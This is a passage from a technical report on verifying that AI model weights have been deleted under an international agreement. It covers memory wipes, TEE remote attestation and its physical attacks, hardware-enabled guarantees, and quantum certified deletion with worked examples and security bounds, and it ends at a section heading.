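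The verifier could also use the same kind of timed request to confirm that a server has loaded an approved model, by asking for random parts of it. This would not interrupt the server's work for a wipe. Cankaya also mentions a forthcoming project called Computational accounting, which fills a machine's main memory, HBM and caches with data from the verifier and tests random locations from outside over the network.

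*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory much more often, every few minutes. After each wipe, the prover would reload an approved model through a fast connection that accepts only files on a list. All other traffic to and from a rack would be limited to about 100 KB per second. At that speed, a secret 3 GB model would take more than eight hours to arrive, and the next wipe would erase whatever part had loaded.

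The proposal requires wiping more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. It assumes a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB each, where a 1 GB model would take up only 0.005% of the memory. The essay calls this "maybe impractical", because verifiers may not know about all the hardware or be able to see the memory that firmware uses. A later note is more optimistic about developing such measures at short notice, but it names proof of memory and repeating the work as the most likely to succeed.

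Amodo's results are still far from this goal. A 43-minute wipe is too slow to repeat every few minutes. With 1 GiB left unwiped per tray, a GB200 rack would have about 19 GB of unwiped memory. This is 0.06% of its HBM and main memory, which is several times the permitted share and enough to hold six of the 3 GB models.

A retired model the size of the example is easier to keep out. At 100 KB per second, the 4-bit version would take 58 days to load and the 16-bit version 231 days. At most about 60 GB could be loaded between weekly wipes. Trays without drives would lose 0.4% of their working time to a 43-minute wipe each week. If each tray also had 15 TB of drives that took 25 hours to wipe, it would lose about 15%.

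A prover that still had a copy of the model would then have trouble using it on the monitored machines. It could try to bring the copy in on a portable drive, so guards would have to check what people carried into the building. It could also run the model in a data centre that the verifier didn't know about, where there would be no wipes.

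## Remote attestation by trusted hardware

A memory wipe takes a server out of service and requires the verifier to time its replies or isolate it. Remote attestation avoids these problems because the verifier can check a chip's signed statement about its software from anywhere. If that software deletes model weights, the signed statement can serve as evidence that they are gone. However, the verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

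### How a chip identifies its software

Attestation often comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. On recent Intel and AMD processors, the TEE can be a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts. Nvidia extended this protection to its GPUs with the H100 but published few technical details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU. Attestation of the GPU works as follows:

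1. **Key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Measurement.** When the GPU starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings, known as measurements. It combines some of them with its built-in secret to derive a second key, the attestation key. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key.
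3. **Fresh number.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. **Report.** As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the GPU puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key. The prover cannot reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
5. **Check.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values, also from Nvidia.

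The GPU's attestation report covers only the GPU. The program that loads the weights runs in a confidential virtual machine on the main Intel or AMD processor, so the verifier also needs a report from that processor.

### Building a deletion procedure

The prover and the verifier could use attestation to delete a model in these steps:

1. The verifier reads the source code of the program that will hold the weights, compiles it and records its measurement. The program must have no way to export the weights or their key.
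2. The prover starts the program in a TEE. The program generates a new key pair, and the attestation report includes the public key along with the verifier's fresh number.
3. The prover encrypts the model's decryption key with this public key and sends it to the program. The weights arrive as ciphertext, and the program decrypts them inside the TEE.
4. When the time comes to retire the model, the verifier sends another fresh number and an order to delete. The program overwrites the model's key and the decrypted weights, then resets the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, a reset deletes the GPU's session keys and wipes its memory before anything outside can read it.
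5. The TEE signs a statement that contains the new number and identifies the deleted key.

Only ciphertext remains, as after cryptographic erasure. Unlike the owner of Hao and colleagues' security chip, the verifier has read the deletion software and can check that the TEE ran it.

On its own, a valid signature proves only that someone with access to a certified attestation key signed the statement after the verifier chose the number. To conclude that the TEE has deleted the key, the verifier must also trust the following:

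| Trusted element | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | The maker certifies a key for a fake chip, and the prover signs whatever it likes |
| Firmware | A flaw lets the prover read the TEE or run a different program from the one in the report |
| Measured program | The program has an overlooked way to export the weights, or misses a copy of the key when deleting |
| Physical security | The prover extracts the weights or the attestation key from the machine |

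Even if all four hold, the program can erase only memory it controls. The prover still controls the rest of the server, including its drives. Attested deletion therefore works only if no unencrypted weights ever existed outside the TEE. A memory wipe would also remove any copy elsewhere in the server.

### Current hardware

TEEs no longer slow AI models down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3% and training by 10 to 13%. Poor configurations reduced performance by 30 to 40%. The study did not test whether the protection would stop an attacker.

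Each B200 had 183 GB of usable memory, giving the server 1.46 TB. The example model would fit at 4 bits per parameter but not at 16. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on ways to verify AI development, including such systems. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes current versions of these systems as typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

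Newer machines extend the protection to more chips. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Even at 183 GB per GPU, such a rack would hold 13 TB in GPU memory. But the verifier would have to attest all of these chips, and the switches between them, as a single system. In the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, Nvidia described this as a challenge.

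Outsiders can check only part of how the hardware works. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers with protection switched on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia has not documented what most of these fields do. The researchers also found that some information about the commands sent to the GPU was unencrypted. They could not reach a conclusion about the route that ordinary GPU programs use to move data, because Nvidia keeps the software secret.

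### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that ties a model's decryption key to approved hardware and software. The specification is meant for developers whose customers want to run a private model on their own machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of software allowed to use them. The developer and a custodian both sign it. The custodian runs a service called a key broker. Before the model can start, the customer's server requests a single-use number from the broker. The server returns attestation reports that link this number to the running software and to a temporary public key. If the reports pass, the broker encrypts the model's key with that public key. A machine that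 forwarded another server's reports would receive a key it could not decrypt.

The specification also requires the server to renew its permission at regular intervals, and to stop running the model and wipe the key if the permission lapses. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE acknowledges that a Python program's change of state does not establish that the memory is clear. Siddique also warns that an approved program with an export function can still export the weights.

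According to OPAQUE, the key exchange has run on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process without any of this hardware, using synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the key when Siddique supplied an approved measurement and withheld it when Siddique changed the measurement. This tests the release rule but not the protection of the weights. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

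In OPAQUE's results, two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files. A treaty verifier would need this kind of reproducibility to confirm that the source code it has read matches the measurement in an attestation report.

The manifest protects a developer from its customers, but under a treaty the developer is the party that might cheat. The verifier could act as custodian, holding the model's key but never the encrypted weights, and refuse to renew permission once the model was due for retirement. But the developer would have had the weights in readable form before encrypting them, unless they had been sealed since the start of training.

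### Attestation by timing

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on secret keys in the chip by giving the device a calculation that it can finish on time only if it is running the right software.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applied software-based attestation to Nvidia's A100 GPU. The GPU runs a program that computes a checksum of its own code, starting from a random challenge. The program keeps all the GPU's processors and registers busy, so any added instruction should slow it down. A small verifier program, running in an Intel trusted execution environment on the same server, checks both the checksum and the time taken to compute it.

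In the best version, the calculation took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one no-op instruction to the program's loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds. An honest GPU would exceed the limit about 0.5% of the time, and the verifier would then repeat the test.

SAGE assumes that the program runs on the fastest GPU available, because a faster one could otherwise supply the answer. A GPU that was 1% faster would save about 5 milliseconds, which is plenty of time to send a short message from another server in the same building. SAGE also depends on Intel's TEE, so it still requires trusting a chip maker.

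Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TrustCheckpoints*, avoid TEEs altogether. Their method restores a device to a saved state known to be free of malware, then checks that it is really in that state. The device reads its fast memory in a random order and combines each word *v* with a random value *s*, updating a running result by the rule

result = (result × *x* + (*v* XOR *s*)) mod *p*,

where *x* is another random number and *p* is a prime. Malware that stayed in the fast memory would displace some of the correct contents. To compute the right answer, it would have to keep swapping itself with those contents in slower memory, and over many passes the delays would add up. On a small ARM board, checking 192 KB took about 10 seconds with 500 passes, enough to detect a single malicious instruction.

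Both methods show what a device is running, whereas a memory wipe shows that the device has no room for anything else. SAGE checks 512 KB, less than 0.002% of an A100's memory, and the weights could be in the rest. TrustCheckpoints can scan more memory, but an idle file on a drive would cause no delay because it would never need to move during the test. A verifier could use either method to start a trustworthy erasing program, which would then have to fill the remaining memory. Speed would be a problem for TrustCheckpoints, since one pass over the 1 TB of main memory in a GB200 tray would take 28 hours at the prototype's rate.

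*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a related method that uses timing to identify a particular GPU and its location without a vendor's key. This could help a verifier notice that the prover had swapped a machine, but it does not show what the machine has stored.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated TEEs when the attacker had physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reports that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on machines with DDR5 and defeated the latest confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on these virtual machines, and the researchers showed that TEE.fail broke it too.

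Intel and AMD responded with advisories saying that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. Gu and colleagues also list other flaws in the two companies' TEEs, published up to 2026, that need firmware updates.

The companies' position makes sense for a cloud customer, who mainly wants protection from other customers and from the provider's software. Under a treaty, however, the prover owns the building and can work on the machines unobserved for months. *RFC 9334* describes a general architecture in which a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but distrust the same devices in someone else's hands, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible.

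A stolen attestation key would defeat the deletion procedure. The prover could run an ordinary program outside any TEE, sign reports as if it were inside one, and later sign a false deletion statement. As Pogorelec notes, the verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. If the verifier accepted any chip from a given maker, one stolen key would be enough to forge these reports. The verifier could reduce this risk by accepting only chips on an agreed list and inspecting them.

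Nvidia's threat model also excludes attacks that open up the GPU to read its memory, where the weights are unencrypted while the model runs. Such an attack would probably destroy the chip, which might deter a thief with one GPU, but a state with thousands could sacrifice many of them to recover a valuable model.

### Why rivals may not trust the same chip

Suppose the United States had to prove to China that it had deleted a model from Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia, an American company, certifies the chips' keys, runs the revocation service and publishes the approved measurements. China would have to believe that the US government could not make Nvidia certify a false key. If China were the prover, it might worry that the chips could secretly leak its weights. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to withstand pressure from foreign governments, let alone from their own.

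Someone could also alter a chip during manufacturing. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers created a hidden flaw by changing how impurities were distributed in the silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the flaw was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection against tampering in the supply chain. It recommends that neutral organisations carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

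Nuclear arms control offers a discouraging precedent. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." A modern GPU is far more complex than anything those researchers attempted.

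These objections are weaker when both parties trust the same vendor. Two American companies that had agreed to retire their models might accept Nvidia's signatures, especially if a third party guarded the servers. For hostile states, attestation from inside an adversary's data centre is probably insufficient by itself, according to the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*.

### Separate chips, seals and guards

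Cankaya proposes instead that each side use chips it made itself. Both sides' chips receive the same data and do the same calculation, and the system releases the result only if their outputs match. Optical splitters let each side see exactly what the other's equipment sends. These splitters are pieces of glass fibre with no software or circuits, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

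Remote attestation works well for checking calculations but is harder to apply to deletion. A chip that has secretly kept a key can send the same confirmation as one that has destroyed it. The prover and verifier could instead split the model's key into two random strings that give the key when XORed, and each store one string in their own chip. Once the verifier's chip had destroyed its string, the other would be useless. But some processor would have to combine the strings whenever the model ran, and the prover could try to steal the complete key there.

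Physical protection would make such theft harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for AI treaties should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. This approach suits covert adversaries, because a seal they could not open and replace unnoticed would deter them. Cankaya considers seals a useful extra layer but does not expect them to give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, so also assumes cameras, sensors or vetted guards.

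Guards would have to protect the machines for as long as the machines held the weights, which could be years, whereas inspectors need only a few weeks to watch the prover destroy its drives. Attested deletion therefore saves little inspection work unless the guards are already there for another purpose, such as monitoring how the data centre is used.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would build some of this protection into AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea in a series of reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor would monitor every instruction and data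 transfer, so that it could enforce agreed limits and prove compliance without revealing the details of the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips with the necessary parts built in and additions to existing chips.

For deletion, the guarantee processor could hold the key to the encrypted weights, block any transfer of unencrypted weights and destroy the key on the agreed date. The enclosure could also erase the key if anyone opened it, as some bank security modules already do. The prover would then have to get past the enclosure without triggering the erasure, rather than just gain access to the server.

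The two sides would still have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. Ansari notes that its designers recommend basing it on open-source security chips, which would let both sides study the design but would not show that a factory had followed it exactly. Putting all the enforcement in one processor also creates a single point of failure, and researchers have not yet established how much the processor would slow the AI chip.

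FlexHEGs remain a proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop governance mechanisms of this kind and another four years to deploy them widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. An agreement signed before then would have to cover models running on chips without these mechanisms.

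## How quantum certified deletion works

Anyone holding an encrypted file on an ordinary drive can copy it before deleting it and read the copy later if they learn the key. Quantum certified deletion prevents this by storing part of the ciphertext in particles that nobody can copy. The recipient deletes the message by measuring the particles in a particular way, and the results serve as a certificate.

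Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, were the first to define certified deletion for encryption. They compare it to returning a locked safe. If Bob, the prover, returns the safe unopened to Alice, the verifier, she knows that he can't reach its contents, even if he later finds the key. With an ordinary digital ciphertext, Bob could make a copy, compute any certificate from one and keep the other.

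### Qubits and BB84 states

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system that gives one of two results when someone measures it. A single photon can serve as one, with horizontal polarisation standing for 0 and vertical polarisation for 1. Physicists write these states as |0⟩ and |1⟩. The photon can also be in a combination of the two,

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

such as a diagonal polarisation. Measuring it then gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement also changes the qubit to match the result, so measuring it again reveals nothing more about α and β.

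Alice can store an ordinary bit in a qubit using either of two bases:

- In the **computational basis**, |0⟩ stands for 0 and |1⟩ for 1.
- In the **Hadamard basis**, |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 stands for 0 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 stands for 1.

If Bob measures in the basis Alice used, he gets her bit. If he measures |+⟩ or |−⟩ in the computational basis, he gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the qubit no longer holds any information about which of the two states it was in. The same happens if he measures |0⟩ or |1⟩ in the Hadamard basis. These four states are called BB84 states, after a method for sharing secret keys that Bennett and Brassard published in 1984.

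Bob can't get around this by copying the qubit and measuring one copy in each basis. Suppose a machine could copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, turning them into the pairs |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine would turn |+⟩ into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. But two copies of |+⟩ would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state. So no machine can copy the states of both bases, which is a case of the no-cloning theorem. If Bob knows which basis Alice used, however, he can measure the qubit and prepare as many copies as he likes, so Alice has to keep the bases secret.

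### The scheme step by step

Broadbent and Islam's scheme uses *m* qubits, of which *s* hide the message and *k* serve to check the deletion:

1. **Making the key.** Alice picks the *k* check positions at random and chooses a random bit for each. She also picks a hash function and a random string *u* as long as the message. All of this is the key.
2. **Preparing the qubits.** Alice chooses a random bit for each of the *s* message positions. She prepares the message positions in the computational basis and the check positions in the Hadamard basis.
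3. **Masking the message.** She hashes the *s* bits down to a string *x* as long as the message. She sends Bob the qubits together with the ordinary string message ⊕ *x* ⊕ *u*, where ⊕ stands for XOR.
4. **Reading.** If Bob receives the key, he measures the message positions in the computational basis, recomputes *x* and removes both masks.
5. **Deleting.** If Bob wants to delete the message instead, he measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends Alice the *m* results. This certificate is an ordinary string of bits.
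6. **Checking.** Alice compares the certificate with her own bits at the check positions and ignores the rest. She accepts if the share of errors is below a threshold δ.

The string *u* keeps the message secret until Bob has the key. Deletion destroys the bits Bob needs to compute the mask *x*, so he can't remove it even with the key. Alice also sends encrypted error-correction data, because real qubits are noisy. Alice and Bob need only prepare and measure single qubits, which is much easier than building a quantum computer.

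### An example with eight qubits

Suppose Alice encrypts the one-bit message 1 using four message positions and four check positions. For simplicity, the hash is the XOR of the four message-position bits, and she leaves out *u* and the error correction.

| Qubit | Alice's basis | Alice's bit | Bob deletes (all Hadamard) | Bob reads (all computational) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational | 1 | random | 1 |
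| 2 | Hadamard | 0 | 0 | random |
| 3 | Hadamard | 1 | 1 | random |
| 4 | Computational | 0 | random | 0 |
| 5 | Hadamard | 1 | 1 | random |
| 6 | Computational | 1 | random | 1 |
| 7 | Computational | 1 | random | 1 |
| 8 | Hadamard | 0 | 0 | random |

The XOR of the bits at positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 is 1, so Alice sends the masked bit 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If Bob deletes honestly, he gets the correct bits at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, and Alice accepts. His results at the message positions are random, so he learns nothing about the mask from them.

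A cheater could measure everything in the computational basis, keep the results and wait for the key. With the key, he would know which four results to combine to read the message. But he also has to send a certificate, and his results at the check positions are random. He passes only if all four check results are right, which has probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With 128 check positions, the probability falls to 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

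Bob has other options, such as measuring only some of the qubits or entangling them with a quantum memory and measuring later. A security proof has to cover all of these.

### The security game

Broadbent and Islam define security through a game between Alice and an adversary with unlimited computing power. The adversary acts in three stages:

1. **Choosing a message.** The adversary picks any message and gives it to Alice. She encrypts either this message or a string of zeros of the same length.
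2. **Producing a certificate.** The adversary receives the ciphertext and sends Alice a certificate. It may keep any other information, including qubits.
3. **Guessing.** If Alice accepts the certificate, the adversary receives the whole key. It answers 1 if it thinks that she encrypted its message.

Let *p*₁ be the probability that Alice accepts and the adversary answers 1 when she encrypted the adversary's message, and let *p*₀ be the same probability when she encrypted zeros. The scheme is secure if the difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁ is negligible for every adversary.

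In the eight-qubit example, the cheater who reads everything has *p*₁ = 1/16 and *p*₀ = 0, a difference of about 0.06. A cheater can do better by measuring each qubit in a basis halfway between the two, which gives the right bit about 85% of the time, whichever basis Alice used. The cheater then passes all four checks with probability 53% and guesses the XOR correctly with probability 62.5%, so the difference is about 0.13. With 128 qubits of each kind, this difference falls below 1 in 10²⁸. That is still far more than the 1 in 2¹²⁸ from reading everything, so reading everything is not the best attack at that size either.

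The definition counts only the cases where the adversary both passes and answers 1. No scheme could meet a definition based on what an adversary knows given that it passed, because an adversary can read the message and guess the certificate. The guess is rarely right, but when it is, the adversary passes and knows the whole message.

Bob must send his certificate before he receives the key, because the key would tell him the bases. He could then measure positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 in the computational basis to read the message, and positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the Hadamard basis to produce a perfect certificate. Certified deletion therefore works only while the recipient cannot read the message, since no certificate can show that he has forgotten a message he has already decrypted.

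The mask *u* already hides the message completely from anyone without the key, so the certificate only adds protection if the key leaks later. The game therefore has to reveal the key at some point.

### Why cheating fails

The proof starts by supposing that Alice instead creates pairs of entangled qubits, sends Bob one from each pair and later measures her own in the bases she chooses. Bob would see no difference, but Alice can now wait for the certificate before choosing the check positions. These positions are therefore a random sample that Bob could not have anticipated.

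If Bob's certificate is nearly correct in the sample, it would very probably also have been nearly correct at the message positions, had Alice measured those in the Hadamard basis too. An uncertainty relation turns this into a limit on what Bob can know about the bits Alice actually used. Leaving out a small allowance for failure, it is

*H*min(*X* | *E*) + *H*max(*Z* | *Z*′) ≥ *s*.

*X* is the bit string Alice gets at the message positions in the computational basis, and *E* is everything Bob has kept. *H*min measures how hard *X* is for Bob to guess, and equals *t* if his best guess is right with probability 2^(−*t*). *Z* is the string Alice would have got in the Hadamard basis, and *Z*′ is the matching part of Bob's certificate. *H*max is roughly the number of extra bits Bob would need to work out *Z* from *Z*′.

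If Bob's certificate is almost perfect, *H*max is close to zero. *H*min must then be close to *s*, so Bob has hardly any chance of guessing *X*. Because he might still know a few of its bits, Alice hashes *X* to a shorter string that looks almost completely random to him.

For an *n*-bit message, Broadbent and Islam's final bound is

|*p*₀ − *p*₁| ≤ 2^(−(*s*(1 − *h*(δ + ν)) − *n*)/2) + 4 exp(−*sk*²ν² / (*m*(*k* + 1))).

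Here *h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*), and ν is a margin for the difference between the error rates in the sample and elsewhere. It can be any number above 0 and up to 1/2 − δ. The first term covers what Bob may still know after the hashing, and the second covers the chance that the sample was misleading.

Suppose Alice encrypts a 256-bit message with 4,000 qubits of each kind and tolerates 1% errors. With ν = 0.1, the first term is negligible and the second is about 8 in a billion. For a one-bit message with 128 qubits of each kind and no errors allowed, the formula gives about 2% at best. The theorem covers every possible attack, but small systems may be much safer than the formula indicates.

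### Other approaches to proving deletion

Broadbent and Islam built on several earlier ideas. In 2014, Unruh designed an encryption scheme whose recipient could prove that he had returned a quantum ciphertext, but only by sending back the qubits themselves. Fu and Miller showed in 2018 that ordinary messages could be enough to prove the deletion of a single bit, even if the quantum devices were malicious.

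Coiteux-Roy and Wolf worked on the problem independently in *Proving Erasure* (2019). They too encoded the message in one basis and used the other to prove deletion. But their work does not concern encryption, so they did not consider what happens when a key leaks. It better suits a client who stores a backup with a company and later wants proof that the company has erased it. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) describes the security of their approach as partial.

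### Deletion that survives unlimited computing power

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice needs a new secret key for every message. Public-key encryption is more convenient, because anyone can encrypt with a key that the recipient has published. But a public-key ciphertext contains enough information to determine the message, which stays secret only because the calculation is difficult. Someone who stored the ciphertext could decrypt it later with a better algorithm or a faster computer.

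Early public-key versions of certified deletion did not fully solve this problem. Under their definitions, the adversary received the secret key after deletion but still had limited computing power. Bartusek and Khurana proved that once Bob has produced a valid certificate, he cannot recover the message even with unlimited computing power.

Their construction is also simpler. To encrypt one bit *b*, Alice does the following:

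1. She chooses two random strings. One gives the bits to store in the qubits, and the other, θ, gives the basis for each.
2. She computes *b*′, the XOR of *b* with all the bits stored in the computational basis.
3. She sends Bob the qubits, along with an ordinary encryption of θ and *b*′.

Bob deletes the bit as before, by measuring every qubit in the Hadamard basis. Almost any encryption scheme works in step 3, as long as it resists quantum computers. It has to keep θ secret only until Bob has sent his certificate. If he broke the encryption before then, he could read the message and still pass the check. If he breaks it later, he learns which qubits he should have measured in the computational basis, but his Hadamard measurements have already destroyed their contents.

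The proof had to avoid a circular argument, which *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The mask looks random to Bob only if θ is hidden, but *b*′ depends on θ. Bartusek and Khurana replaced *b*′ with a random guess, which is right half the time, and brought in the real message only after Bob had sent his certificate. This loosens the proof's bound by only a factor of two.

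They also had to show that Bob loses the information permanently even with ordinary encryption, which a powerful enough computer can break. They used a test that checks whether Bob's certificate is nearly correct at the message positions as well. Because the test is quick to run, someone could use it to break the encryption if Bob behaved differently when the encryption contained zeros instead of θ. Bob must therefore have destroyed almost all of the information while the encryption was still unbroken.

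The guess works well for one bit, but a guess at a whole *n*-bit message would be right only once in 2^*n* tries, so longer messages needed a separate group of qubits for each bit. Chung and colleagues applied the guess to one small part of the message at a time while encoding the message as a whole. For long messages, this brings the number of qubits close to the number of message bits.

The same method works with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The server can compute on the qubits, return the result, reverse the computation and then delete the data. If it tried to save an ordinary encrypted copy along the way, to break the encryption later, it would have to measure the qubits, which would prevent it from reversing the computation and producing a valid certificate. Bartusek and Khurana's guarantee assumes that the server follows the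 instructions during the computation, but it holds however the server cheats afterwards.

### Certificates that anyone can check

In both schemes, only Alice can check the certificate, because only she knows the bases and her bits at the check positions. She can't publish these in advance without helping Bob cheat. A publicly verifiable scheme has a separate checking key that she can publish safely. Under a treaty, other governments could then check a certificate without relying on Alice's word.

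Chung and colleagues trace how researchers reduced the assumptions needed for this. Poremba's 2022 scheme relied on an unproven conjecture about a particular hash function. In 2023, Bartusek, Khurana and Poremba proved what the scheme needed, assuming that the learning with errors problem is hard. Later work showed that any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) is enough. Chung and colleagues added public checking to their more compact scheme by assuming that the short integer solution problem is hard.

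In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026), the recipient produces the quantum part of the ciphertext on its own machine, and the other messages are ordinary bits. This could remove the need for a quantum link between the two sides, although the recipient would still need a quantum device. The paper also includes a publicly verifiable version.

### Did the attacks of 2026 weaken the assumptions?

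Broadbent and Islam's scheme does not depend on any calculation being hard. The public-key and publicly verifiable versions do, and many of them use one of these two problems:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Someone multiplies a public random matrix *A* by a secret vector *s*, adds a small random error *e* to each entry and publishes *b* = *As* + *e*, with all numbers reduced modulo *q*. The task is to find *s*. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve it quickly.
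- **Short integer solution (SIS).** Given a random matrix *A*, the task is to find a vector *z* of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that *Az* = 0 modulo *q*.

Both problems involve lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Practical systems often use structured lattices, in which an algebraic rule generates a large matrix from a few random numbers. The structure makes keys smaller but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are structured versions of LWE.

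In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, for some of these structured problems. Its running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of the structured parts. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth, which is much faster. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

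The attack is still far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the current American standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the attack has an advantage only at extremely large values of *n*, whereas the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. Both expect researchers to look for improvements.

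Ordinary computers can also attack some structured versions of learning with errors slightly faster than expected, at least in theory. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written mostly by ChatGPT, derives such an attack from the methods that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October but does not claim that the attack is practical.

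Unstructured lattices have held up better. According to CIRG, Anthropic reported no faster attack on the mainstream systems that use them, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The main new attack on plain LWE is modest. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can solve certain versions in time 2^Θ(*n*/ln ln *n*). The divisor ln ln *n* grows extremely slowly, from about 1.9 when *n* is 1,000 to 3 when *n* is above 500 million.

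For certified deletion, the results are mainly a reason to avoid structured lattices. Bartusek and Khurana's homomorphic scheme relies on standard LWE, and the publicly verifiable schemes can use SIS or one-way functions. Choosing Ring-LWE for speed would be riskier, especially if the ciphertext had to be stored for decades before deletion. Messages already deleted with a valid certificate are safe from all of these attacks because nothing remains to decrypt.

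### A test with photons

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration. The researchers stored information in the twist of a photon's wavefront, called its orbital angular momentum. A photon can have many amounts of twist, so it can carry more than one bit. They tested sets of two, four and eight states (the number of states is the dimension), each with two incompatible bases, as with BB84 states.

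Alice's equipment set the twist of each photon, and Bob's equipment tested whether the photon was in a chosen state. The researchers measured the error rate for every combination of state and basis. They used these rates to calculate how many secret bits each message photon could carry.

| Dimension | Error rate | Highest tolerable error rate | Secret bits per message photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
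| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

All three error rates were well below the limit. More dimensions let each photon carry more information, but the gain from four to eight was small because errors tripled. About 1,000 photons per second passed through the equipment, so sending the 8,000 qubits of the earlier example would take at least eight seconds. Bob's device was also inefficient because it could test for only one state at a time.

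The experiment had no quantum memory to hold the photons, so Bob had to decide whether to read or delete each one as it arrived. He could not store a ciphertext and delete it months later. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest an application that needs no storage. Alice keeps sending fresh encryption keys or software licences, and Bob deletes each one and proves he has done so, until he wants to use one. Later experiments are hard to find, and most of the progress since 2023 has been in theory.

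## What quantum deletion would require of model weights

Applying quantum certified deletion to an AI model would require storing the weights in qubits and preventing the recipient from decrypting them before deleting them. The second requirement is hard to meet if the recipient wants to run the model.

### Counting the qubits

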